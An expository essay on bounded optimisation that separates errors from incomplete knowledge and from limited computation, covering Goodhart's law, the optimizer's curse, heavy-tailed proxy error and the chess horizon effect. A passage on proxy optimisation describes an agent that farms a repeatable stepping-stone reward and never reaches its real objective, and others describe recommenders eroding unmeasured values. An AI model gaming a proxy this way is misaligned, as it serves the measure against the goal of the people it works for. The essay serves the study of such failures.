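# Incomplete knowledge and insufficient computation as sources of error in bounded optimisation

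## What are the two sources of error, and how do they add up?

A bounded optimiser is a person, organisation or program that tries to choose the best action with limited knowledge and limited computation. It can choose badly because its information is wrong or incomplete, which makes a poor action look best, or because it fails to work out the best action from accurate information. For example, a driver with an outdated map may follow the shortest marked route into a closed road, while a driver with a perfect map but only ten seconds to plan may miss the shortest route. The first driver needs a better map and the second needs more planning time, and neither remedy would help the other driver. Most decision-makers have both limitations at once, and reducing only one of them can then make the result worse.

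The usual starting point is the social scientist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). It criticised the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows the relevant facts about his surroundings, has settled preferences, and can calculate which course of action he would rank highest. Simon wanted to replace this ideal with a kind of rational behaviour compatible with both "the access to information and the computational capacities" that real organisms possess. The name "bounded rationality" followed two years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the ideal Simon rejected similarly, as an agent with complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve the resulting optimisation problem.

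Simon continued to treat incomplete knowledge and insufficient computation together for the rest of his career. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, blames people's poor grasp of consequences on both limited computing power and uncertainty in the outside world. Simon (2008), in *Rationality, Bounded*, an encyclopaedia entry, refers to limitations "of both knowledge and computational capacity". The economist Dequech (2001), in *Bounded rationality, institutions and uncertainty*, draws a sharper distinction between the lack of knowledge that complexity causes and what he calls fundamental uncertainty.

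### Each error by itself

Chess comes close to a pure case of computation error. Both players know every rule, see the whole board and agree about what counts as winning. Simon and Schaeffer (1992) write in *The game of chess* that "Difficulty in chess is computational difficulty". In the 1955 paper, Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking for a clearly won position instead of scoring every line, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried. A program without such shortcuts is too slow to be useful in a game. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe a chess program that will choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. They call such a program "calculatively rational" because it eventually returns what would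 have been the right choice when it started computing.

Examples of ignorance without computational difficulty are just as easy to find. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of scientific journal editors, who would ideally know whether a study will replicate before they accept it. That information is not available in the short term, and no amount of thought will produce it. In Simon's example, the missing information is about the chooser's own tastes, since an organism cannot know how much it likes cheese until it has eaten some.

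The standard definition of a rational agent lets us separate the two sources of error in theory. In Russell and Subramanian's account, a perfectly rational agent always acts to maximise expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability), using probabilities from its own beliefs. Such an agent makes no computation error, however little it knows, but it may still do badly because it need not be omniscient.

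An example in the appendix to Simon's 1955 paper, about selling a house, shows both errors. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price, takes the highest offer above it, and waits another day if none comes. If the seller knows the probability distribution of offers on every remaining day, the best acceptance price for today equals the expected sale price from waiting and pricing optimally afterwards. If there is a last day on which the house is certain to sell, the seller can calculate this price by working backwards from that day. In an invented example where tomorrow is the last day and the expected price then is $15,000, an offer of $16,000 today is worth taking. A seller who wrongly believes tomorrow's expected price is $17,000 will refuse it because of incomplete knowledge. Another seller, with sixty days left and correct distributions for all of them, may refuse an equally good offer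 because the backward calculation is too much work, and an onlooker could not tell the two refusals apart. Simon thought that real sellers mostly do not make these calculations, and instead start with a high price, watch the offers that come in, and adjust.

### The true goal and the proxy

To add the two errors, we need a common scale and some notation. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write G for the true goal, a function that assigns a value to each state of a system, and M for the proxy, a function on the same states that the decision-maker uses to choose. Their decision-maker is a regulator who acts on M because incomplete knowledge rules out acting on G. G and M can also apply to actions if we define the value of an action as the value of its outcome.

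M need not be an official statistic. It is whatever the optimiser ranks actions by, and that may be an exam score, a profit forecast or a hunch. The chooser in Simon's 1955 model has information about which outcomes follow from which action, and a pay-off function that puts a value on each outcome. With these ingredients one can see where M and G part company. Suppose that outcome s really follows action a with probability P(s|a) and really has the value V(s), while the optimiser believes in p(s|a) and v(s). Then, summing over all outcomes,

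G(a) = Σ P(s|a) · V(s)

M(a) = Σ p(s|a) · v(s)

M can be wrong because p is wrong, which reflects missing knowledge of the world, or because v is wrong, which reflects missing knowledge of the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which studies agents that are part of the world they act in, lists "We don't know what we want" among the main problems of giving a machine its values. *Building less-flawed metrics* counts confusion about the goal as one of four high-level causes of failure in metrics. Another is the difficulty of finding suitable data, which is a case of missing knowledge of the world. For example, nutrition researchers rely on people's reports of their own diets, which are easy to collect but inaccurate. The main subject here is the world's structure, and ignorance of the goal is discussed where it changes the argument.

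Whether bad luck counts as error depends on what P stands for. If P stands for the real chances, a pedestrian who leaves the umbrella at home because of a correct forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain, and gets wet, has lost nothing by the standard of G. If P instead assigns probability 1 to whatever actually happens, the pedestrian has lost something through missing knowledge despite reasoning perfectly well, so "knowledge error" on this stricter reading does not imply blame.

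Simon's 1934–35 field study of public recreation in Milwaukee suggests why people rank actions by M. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree about the objectives but constantly quarrelled about money, one wanting more for physical upkeep and the other more for play supervision. The textbook economic solution was to balance the marginal return of one against that of the other, but they could not do this because nobody had a measurable relation between dollars spent and recreation provided. One saw a playground as a green oasis in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place where children could play with adult guidance. Simon concluded in his Nobel lecture that when people cannot connect a goal with actions, they judge their decisions by subordinate goals that they can connect. Which subordinate goal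 they choose depends on what they happen to know, where they sit in the organisation, and sometimes their self-interest.

A proxy can arise from a shortage of knowledge or a shortage of computation. *The sterile society* argues that directly optimising a complex, many-sided goal often takes too much computation, so living systems gravitate to simpler indicators that correlate with the goal. *Proxyeconomics* makes a similar point about the limited resources for building a measure, since a standardised test has only so many items and a journal only so many reviewers.

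Problems start when someone optimises the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People now call both statements Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, and they sort these cases into four types by mechanism. El-Mhamdi and Hoang sort by consequence. Under their weak law, over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and under their strong law it is harmful. Here, "proxy failure" means either outcome.

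### The shortfall and its two parts

Suppose now that the optimiser faces a finite list of available actions. Its search budget is the amount of computation it has for comparing them, and the simplest way to count that is by the number of actions it can examine, k. It works out M correctly for each action it examines, and takes the one with the highest M. Simon's model has a similar shape, since his chooser picks from a "considered" subset of the alternatives that are objectively open. (Simon's chooser may stop at the first satisfactory option, a rule he named satisficing. The optimiser here looks at all k and takes the highest.)

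Write "best" for the available action with the highest G, "best by M" for the available action with the highest M, and "chosen" for the action with the highest M among those examined. The shortfall is the true value that the optimiser misses, G(best) − G(chosen). Subtract G(best by M) and add it back, and the shortfall falls into two parts:

G(best) − G(chosen) = [G(best) − G(best by M)] + [G(best by M) − G(chosen)]

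This is algebra, and it holds for any goal, proxy and budget. The first bracket is the knowledge error, the loss that would remain after a complete search had found the action the optimiser's proxy ranks highest. It is never negative, because no available action has a higher G than the best one. The second bracket is the computation error, which compares the complete search with the one the optimiser actually made.

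The computation error can have either sign. A complete search never lowers the proxy value, since M(best by M) is by definition at least as high as M(chosen). But the bracket contains G, and an action with a higher M need not have a higher G. If the action with the highest M has a lower G than the one the optimiser chose, the bracket is negative and stopping early improved the outcome. If the same action is highest on both M and G, the bracket cannot be negative, however much the rankings of the other actions differ, so stopping early either worsens the outcome or makes no difference.

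Statisticians similarly divide a fitted model's excess error into three parts, which come from the limited class of models, the limited data, and stopping the optimisation before it reaches the best fit.

Only the ranking that M produces affects the result, so doubling every proxy value changes nothing. G must be a scale on which differences are meaningful, because the formula subtracts one true value from another. Simon noted that for many purposes it is enough to know which outcome the chooser prefers. Adding up errors also requires knowing by how much. He also doubted that people have one consistent scale for weighing, say, salary against climate when comparing jobs. Without one, the shortfall has no single value.

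An optimiser may also fail to consider an action at all. This is a computation error if more computation would have brought the action up, and a knowledge error if no amount of search would have reached it because the optimiser's model doesn't include it. Simon blurred this line in 1955 when he wrote that one may regard an alternative the organism does not consider as one about which it has no information at all, since any outcome might follow from it. His remark hints at a later dispute over whether uncertainty about what one's own knowledge implies (logical uncertainty) is just more ignorance.

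When a planner simplifies a problem to save computation, the formula counts the resulting loss as if it came from ignorance. In his Nobel lecture, Simon describes a method he worked out with three colleagues for smoothing production and employment in a factory with fluctuating orders. The full problem required too much computation. If the planner assumes that all the cost functions are quadratic, the best rule becomes a simple linear one that anybody can calculate, and the planner needs only the expected value of future sales, not the whole distribution. The planner then finds the exact optimum of the simplified problem, so the second bracket is zero and any loss appears in the first. Simon saw two ways to handle an intractable problem, finding an optimal solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and held that neither is better in general. A planner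 who chooses the simplified world accepts a loss in the first bracket to eliminate the second, and one who chooses the more realistic world does the reverse.

Lastly, the shortfall is a strict measure, because it compares the chosen action with the best one available, even if no optimiser with the same knowledge and computation could have found it. Russell and Subramanian prefer a standard they call bounded optimality, which an agent meets if it behaves as well as possible given its computational resources. An agent can meet that standard and still have a large shortfall.

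### Five actions

A hypothetical example illustrates the two sources of error. It has five actions, A to E. The proxy rises steadily from A to E, while the true value rises at first and then falls.

| Action | Proxy value M | True value G |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 1 |

For example, a school might rank five timetables by expected test scores, the proxy value, from A with the least drilling to E with nothing but drilling. Some drilling helps pupils learn, but too much crowds out everything else. The optimiser examines the first k timetables in alphabetical order and chooses the one with the highest proxy value, which is always the last one it examined. The best timetable is C, with a true value of 7, and the shortfall is 7 minus the true value of the chosen timetable.

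| Search budget k | Chosen action | True value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | C | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | D | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | E | 1 | 6 |

More search helps up to k = 3 and hurts after that. An optimiser with the full budget of five does worse than one that can look at only one action. Its knowledge stays the same as k increases, and the proxy value of its choice rises at every step.

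E is the best action according to M, so the knowledge error is 7 − 1 = 6 whatever the budget. The computation error is 1 minus the true value of the chosen action, which gives −1, −3, −6, −4 and 0 for the five budgets. At k = 3 the two errors cancel exactly. The optimiser chooses the best action despite a badly wrong proxy, because it happens to run out of computation at that point.

These results depend on the order in which the optimiser examines the actions, and alphabetical order is a favourable one. If E came first, the optimiser would pick it at every budget and the shortfall would always be 6. If the optimiser examines k of the five actions at random, the average shortfall for k = 1 to 5 is 3.2, 3.3, 4.2, 5.2 and 6, so each extra action makes the average result worse. In alphabetical order, the results improve from k = 1 to k = 3 because the optimiser meets the moderate actions before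 the extreme ones. Some real searches also start from familiar options and work outwards. Simon pointed out that the market sets the order in which a house seller receives offers, whereas no theory predicted which alternatives a chess player would consider first.

### The order of correction

The formula compares the actual choice with a completed search on the existing proxy, and only then with the best action. In other words, it repairs the computation first and the knowledge afterwards. One could equally well go the other way: keep the search budget as it is, let the optimiser rank the k actions it has examined by G instead of M, and complete the search as a second step. Write "best seen" for the action with the highest true value among those examined. Then

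G(best) − G(chosen) = [G(best) − G(best seen)] + [G(best seen) − G(chosen)]

Here the bracket containing G(best) is the computation error, because it is the loss that remains when the optimiser judges options by the true goal but has not looked at all of them. The other bracket is the knowledge error. Neither error can be negative when they are separated in this order.

When k = 2, the optimiser has looked at A and B and chosen B, which has a true value of 4 and a shortfall of 3. If it completes the search first, it moves to E, and the computation error is 1 − 4 = −3. Correcting its knowledge then moves it from E to C, and the knowledge error is 7 − 1 = 6. If it corrects its knowledge first, it stays at B, because B is also better than A on the true goal, and the knowledge error is 0. Completing the search then moves it from B to C, and the computation error is 3. The two errors add up to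 3 in either order, but the knowledge error is 6, more than the whole shortfall, when the search is completed first and 0 when the knowledge is corrected first.

| Search budget k | Shortfall | Computation completed first (knowledge error, computation error) | Knowledge corrected first (knowledge error, computation error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6, −1 | 0, 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6, −3 | 0, 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 6, −6 | 0, 0 |
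| 4 | 2 | 6, −4 | 2, 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |

The two accounts agree only at k = 5, where there is nothing left to search. Elsewhere they differ because the effect of fixing one source of error depends on whether the other has already been fixed. At k = 2, completing the search alone lowers the true value from 4 to 1, correcting the knowledge alone leaves it at 4, and doing both raises it to 7. Averaging the two accounts is hardly better. It gives a knowledge error of 3 and a computation error of 0, which suggests that the small budget did no damage, but an optimiser that can look only at A and B can never reach C, however much it learns about them.

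Which order to use depends on the proposed change. The account that completes computation first gives the effect of giving the optimiser all the computation it needs while leaving its proxy alone, which at k = 2 is a loss of 3. The other account gives the effect of improving the proxy on an unchanged budget, which is a gain of 0. A statement that "the computation error was 3" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the state of the optimiser's knowledge.

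Even the right account covers only the full repair. The computation error of −3 at k = 2 is the effect of searching all the way to E, and its negative sign means that finishing the search would do harm. Searching a little further can still help, since going from two actions to three takes the optimiser from B to C and gains 3. Whether a partial extension helps depends on how G changes between the action chosen now and the one at the top of the proxy ranking.

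## How does missing knowledge make a proxy fail?

If the optimiser has unlimited search, the whole shortfall is knowledge error, and its size depends on how the proxy comes to differ from the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four types of Goodhart effect. In the regressional type, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. In the extremal type, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary situations but not at the extremes. In the causal type, the optimiser acts on something that accompanies the goal without causing it. In the adversarial type, other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy. Later work has modelled a further case, in which the proxy leaves out part of what matters.

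### Noise

An employer hires one of 100 applicants on the strength of a test. Ability, G, follows a normal bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test score M equals G plus an error X, which follows the same curve and has nothing to do with ability. Because G and X have identical distributions and enter the sum in the same way, each accounts for half of any given score on average:

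E[G | M = m] = m/2

With other normal curves centred on zero, the fraction is var(G) / (var(G) + var(X)), so a noisier test deserves a larger discount.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. Scores are √2 times as spread out as abilities, so the top score averages about 3.55, but the ability of the applicant who earned it averages only about 1.77. An employer who could observe ability directly would have hired someone whose ability averages about 2.51.

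| Applicants | Top score | Ability of top scorer | Ability of best applicant | Shortfall (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

A larger applicant pool increases the shortfall, but it also leads to a better hire. Manheim and Garrabrant think the shortfall is unavoidable, because selecting on an inexact measure always selects for its errors too.

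An employer who takes the top score at face value also expects 3.55 and gets 1.77. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this disappointment in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each alternative and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the winning one is too high on average, because an alternative is more likely to win when its value has been overestimated. If a company tests several versions of a web page and adopts the one with the most sales, later sales will usually fall short of the test result.

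Disappointment is a different quantity from the shortfall, and the two can move in opposite directions. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give revised figures for a simulated choice among three alternatives. When all three have the same true value, disappointment averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, but the shortfall is zero because every choice is equally good. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, disappointment averages only 0.54, but the analyst picks a wrong alternative 27 percent of the time, so the shortfall averages at least 0.27. Disappointment grows with the number of alternatives, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes about two standard deviations for thirty of them.

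Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it, which for the employer means halving every score. This removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking here, so the employer hires the same person and the shortfall stays at 0.73. The correction matters when the employer also has to decide whether to hire at all. If a hire costs 3, an employer who takes a score of 3.55 at face value makes the hire and loses 1.23. The correction also matters when some scores are noisier than others, because it can then change the ranking. A score of 3 on a test with an error variance of 3 implies an expected ability of 0.75, while a score of 2 on the original test implies 1.

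### Extrapolation

A farmer has tried fertiliser doses between 0 and 1 unit, and the true gain from a dose d is 10d − d². The farmer fits the straight line 9d, which is exact at both ends of the tested range and never wrong by more than 0.25 in between. The line predicts that using all 12 units in the shed would give the largest gain, 108. The true gain from 12 units is 120 − 144 = −24, which is 49 less than the gain of 25 from the best dose, 5 units.

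The line failed because maximising a straight line always leads to the end of the scale, where the farmer had no observations. It would have been harmless if the farmer had picked a dose at random from the tested range. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The true relationship is the same everywhere, but the optimiser has too few observations to find it or has chosen a simpler measure, sometimes to save computation. Their example is a machine-learning model that omits the higher powers in a formula because they are small in the observed data, although they dominate beyond that range.

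In the other extremal case, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at some point. Instruments may underestimate the wind once it exceeds the speed they were designed for, so readings near the maximum accompany far more damage than the pattern at lower speeds would suggest. Wind speed also varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a perfect model of the relationship near the ground will be wrong above that layer.

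### Acting on a correlate

Suppose that a pupil's learning and exam mark each equal the pupil's diligence plus independent noise, and that diligence and both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1. Across pupils, each extra mark then goes with half a unit of extra learning on average. A school that admits pupils with marks 4 above the average gets pupils whose learning is, on average, 2 above it. A teacher who raises every pupil's mark by 4 by altering the papers adds no learning. Both could rely on the same records and the same correct correlation, but that correlation describes what happens when someone selects pupils by their marks, and the teacher is changing the marks.

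Manheim and Garrabrant call the teacher's mistake metric manipulation. They also describe milder versions, in which the regulator intervenes on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, or on a link between them. For example, training pupils in general exam technique may raise their marks on two tests but make the marks on each a worse predictor of the marks on the other.

A causal failure can occur without ignorance. Manheim and Garrabrant give another example, in which a regulator uses a wind-speed model to place windmills, and the windmills slow the wind. They attribute such failures either to a mistaken understanding of causes or to a lack of foresight. If a planner knows that windmills slow the wind but has not worked out by how much, the error is one of computation.

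Other people can create the same problems deliberately. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a regulator selects candidates on a score G + X, but an outsider who wants candidates with a high value of H filters the pool first, keeping those with a high product H · X. If X averages zero, this product has no correlation with H across the whole pool, so the filter looks harmless. But the regulator then favours candidates with a large positive X, and among those a high product means a high H, so the regulator unknowingly selects for H. Incentives can also backfire, as in the (possibly invented) story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them.

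### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can be free of noise and still omit something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world described by several attributes. True utility, which corresponds to G, increases with every attribute, while the proxy increases with some and does not depend on the rest. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum value. A machine keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the highest value the resources allow.

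Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the proxy. That would increase the proxy's value, so the process would not yet have converged.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes. Suppose that no attribute can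 fall below 0, and that the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a true utility of 16. The proxy is highest at about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and 0 each of diversity and well-being, where true utility is about 14.1. The highest possible true utility is 20, with 5 of each attribute.

Driving a missing attribute to its floor may not be harmful, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for a condition that guarantees harm. Their condition is that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states that the resources allow and that are worth at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that either exceeds the resources or is worth less than u. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any proxy with an attribute missing and any level of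 true utility, a low enough floor under a missing attribute will force true utility down to that level. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the condition, since each further unit of a favoured attribute then adds less utility for the resources it uses.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. In his example, true utility is happiness x plus beauty y, resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and each has a floor of 0. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximising it produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if both attributes start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. Compactness is too weak because it holds in both cases. It guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and real floors may not be. It is also too strong because it excludes every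 utility function with a lower limit. Transforming the same utility so that it lies between 0 and 1 violates compactness, but maximising happiness still leaves no beauty.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. The state that maximises the proxy then cannot be the best one. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is now above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the status quo. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

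Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem already shows that optimisation drives the omitted attributes to their minimum values, and the condition adds that this is worse than the status quo. The condition is useful because it identifies the question to settle, which is whether any gain in the measured attributes could make up for losing the unmeasured one entirely. Answering that question only requires ranking the states. Neth also defines an "ideal proxy loss", which is the same as the knowledge error, and an "actual proxy loss", which compares the result with the status quo. In the example, the ideal proxy loss is about 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.4 from either starting point, while the actual proxy loss is 1.75 from the first and −0.25 from the second. Neth points out that these results describe where optimisation ends up and imply nothing about how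 soon the damage begins.

Wrong weights can do as much damage as missing attributes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that rewards an agent for reaching a stepping stone towards the real objective. This reward is a twentieth of the reward for reaching the objective, but the agent can collect it repeatedly by staying at the stepping stone. If it reaches the objective, it then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying therefore gives a higher average proxy reward, and the policy that maximises that average never goes on to the objective.

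### Why noise disappoints and other errors do harm

Pursuing the proxy further helps only while the expected value of the goal rises with it. In the hiring example, expected ability rises by half a unit for every extra unit of score, at every score. The top scorer has probably been lucky, but that luck did not reduce their ability. In the recommender example, once the resources are fully used, the proxy can rise only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. The farmer's line keeps rising after the true gain has started to fall.

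Normal curves are a particularly forgiving case. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow a normally distributed error to depend on a normally distributed goal. If a, b and c are the variance of the goal, the variance of the error and the covariance between them, then among options with a proxy value above a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

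m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The multiplier is the same at every threshold. When goal and proxy are positively correlated before selection, it is positive, so raising the threshold on a proxy of this kind keeps improving the selected group as a whole. But Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the correlation between goal and proxy within that group shrinks to zero, so the proxy gets worse at ranking the top candidates against each other. They call this combination the benign form of Goodhart's law.

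### Heavy-tailed error

The forgiving result depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with personal wealth or earthquake damage. Suppose that half of all options are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and that the proxy value is the true value plus an independent error. An option worth 1 then needs an error above m − 1 for its proxy value to exceed m, while an option worth 0 needs an error above m. The ratio of these two probabilities determines what share of the options with proxy values above m are worth 1.

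| Distribution of the error | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 87% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law (chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, for x above 1) | 89% | 77% | 66% | 58% |

With normal errors, raising the threshold always helps. With exponential errors, it makes no difference. With power-law errors, the share of good options falls back towards the 50 percent expected from random picking, because an error above 9 is hardly more likely than an error above 10, so a good option has almost no advantage.

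El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, exponential error makes the expected goal level off, while power-law error makes it rise and then fall back to where it would have been with no selection. When the goal also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest-scoring options. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is both heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal returns to the average of all options as selection gets stricter. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit.

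Selecting by a proxy can do worse than choosing at random only if the proxy's error depends on the goal. Independent errors can at most cancel the benefit of selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors, and strict selection on the proxy drives the expected value of the goal to minus infinity. The error still has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal, so checking the mean and variance would not reveal the problem. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the options with the lowest true value have the largest errors, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a poor option.

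Dependence can do damage without any heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal goal and a proxy that is exact, except that options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4. Almost every option with a very high proxy value then comes from this noisy middle group, so stricter selection stops finding better options. (They give the limit of the expected goal as 0. By direct calculation it is 1, the top of the noisy range, but in either case the gain is limited where independent normal error would have allowed it to grow for ever.)

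It is uncertain how often real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score text as a stand-in for human judgement, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They think the failures others have seen with such models are more likely due to dependence between error and goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang are more worried about systems that change their surroundings, since feedback can produce heavy tails. They simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to like whatever it has shown before, and a proxy that underestimates this effect but is otherwise correct. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8, yet the algorithm with the highest proxy value had a true value of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm. They regard this result as suggestive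 and do not claim that it proves anything about real recommenders.

### What more data would cure

More data of the same kind works best against noise. If the employer gives each of the 100 applicants four tests with independent errors and averages the scores, the error variance falls to a quarter. The top scorer's expected ability rises from 1.77 to 2.24, and the shortfall drops from 0.73 to 0.26. Averaging is less reliable when errors have heavy tails, because one very large error can dominate the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang recommend methods from robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme readings. Taking the median is a simple example.

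The farmer could in principle discover the curve without leaving the tested range. At half a unit, the true gain is 4.75, while the line predicts 4.5. If results vary between plots with a standard deviation of 2, the farmer would need about 256 plots at that dose to reduce the standard error to half of this gap. The farmer would also have to assume that the same curve continues beyond the tested range. A single plot at 10 units would expose the mistake, because the line predicts a gain of 90 there and the true gain is 0. If the relationship changes at some point beyond the tested range, only observations from beyond that point can reveal the change.

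More school records would only give the teacher a more precise estimate of the correlation between marks and learning. To find out what altering marks does, someone has to alter some and then test the pupils separately. Similarly, records of cobra numbers from before the bounty don't show what people will do once they are paid.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the machine already has exact values for the attributes in its proxy, so measuring them again adds nothing. Its designers need to measure an attribute that the proxy leaves out, and they may not know which one. Neth concludes that using several proxies at once helps only partly, since all of them can omit a feature that nobody can measure.

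## How does limited computation make a proxy fail?

Chess players judge positions by proxies because nobody can work out what the rules imply for most positions, and more data would not help. Limited computation can also lead people to leave known facts out of a model, stop searching too soon, or fail to notice a trick by someone who has calculated further.

### Counting pieces

Shannon (1950) pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that every chess position has an exact value. With perfect play by both sides, it is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. In principle, a machine can find this value by following every continuation to the end of the game and working backwards. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10^120. At one continuation per microsecond, the machine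 would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

Shannon contrasts chess with Nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from piles. To evaluate a Nim position, a player writes the size of each pile in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, as with piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches, the player to move is losing. This test lets a Nim player aim directly at the true goal, winning. A chess player also knows all the rules but has no such quick test for whether a position is winning.

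Shannon's substitute was to count material. A queen is worth about 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for things like weak pawns and the number of available moves. The exact value of the position is G, and this count is M. Shannon warned that such principles are generalised from experience and probably all have counterexamples. The count is also meaningless in the middle of an exchange. A player who has just captured a queen is 9 points ahead, but only until the opponent recaptures. Shannon's program would therefore look some moves ahead, count the material at the end of each line of play, and choose the move with the best count, assuming the opponent replies well.

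### The horizon effect

Looking a fixed distance ahead creates its own problem, which Berliner (1973) named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. The programs he studied searched every line to a set depth, followed any remaining captures until the position was quiet, and then evaluated the result. A threat that took effect beyond the set depth and did not begin with a capture did not affect the evaluation.

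Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example in which a program looks three single moves ahead. A black pawn is attacking White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black can advance another pawn to c4 and trap it. The program finds this line and correctly concludes that the bishop is lost.

The program then looks for a better move and finds e5, a pawn move that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop to b3. The search has reached its limit of three moves, and no capture wins the bishop, so the program counts the loss of one pawn instead of a bishop. But Black can still advance the c-pawn to c4, so the bishop is no safer than before.

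After Black takes the pawn, the program searches again and finds the trap again. This time it gives up a rook for a bishop as a diversion. On Shannon's scale, White loses 1 + 2 = 3 points in the two diversions, as much as a bishop is worth, and still loses the trapped bishop. Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves and turn a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

Material in chess is only a proxy for winning, so losing more of it might not change the result. In a position described in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), Black could win easily by giving up a rook, but many early programs gave up four pawns in succession to delay losing the rook, which turned the win into a draw. When Friedel tried the position on a modern engine with a thousandth of a second per move, the engine still won for Black. The rules had not changed, but programs had become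 faster and their search methods had improved.

Searching a little further only partly solves the problem. Some programmers in Berliner's time extended the most promising line by two single moves. This revealed threats that could be carried out in one move but missed slower ones.

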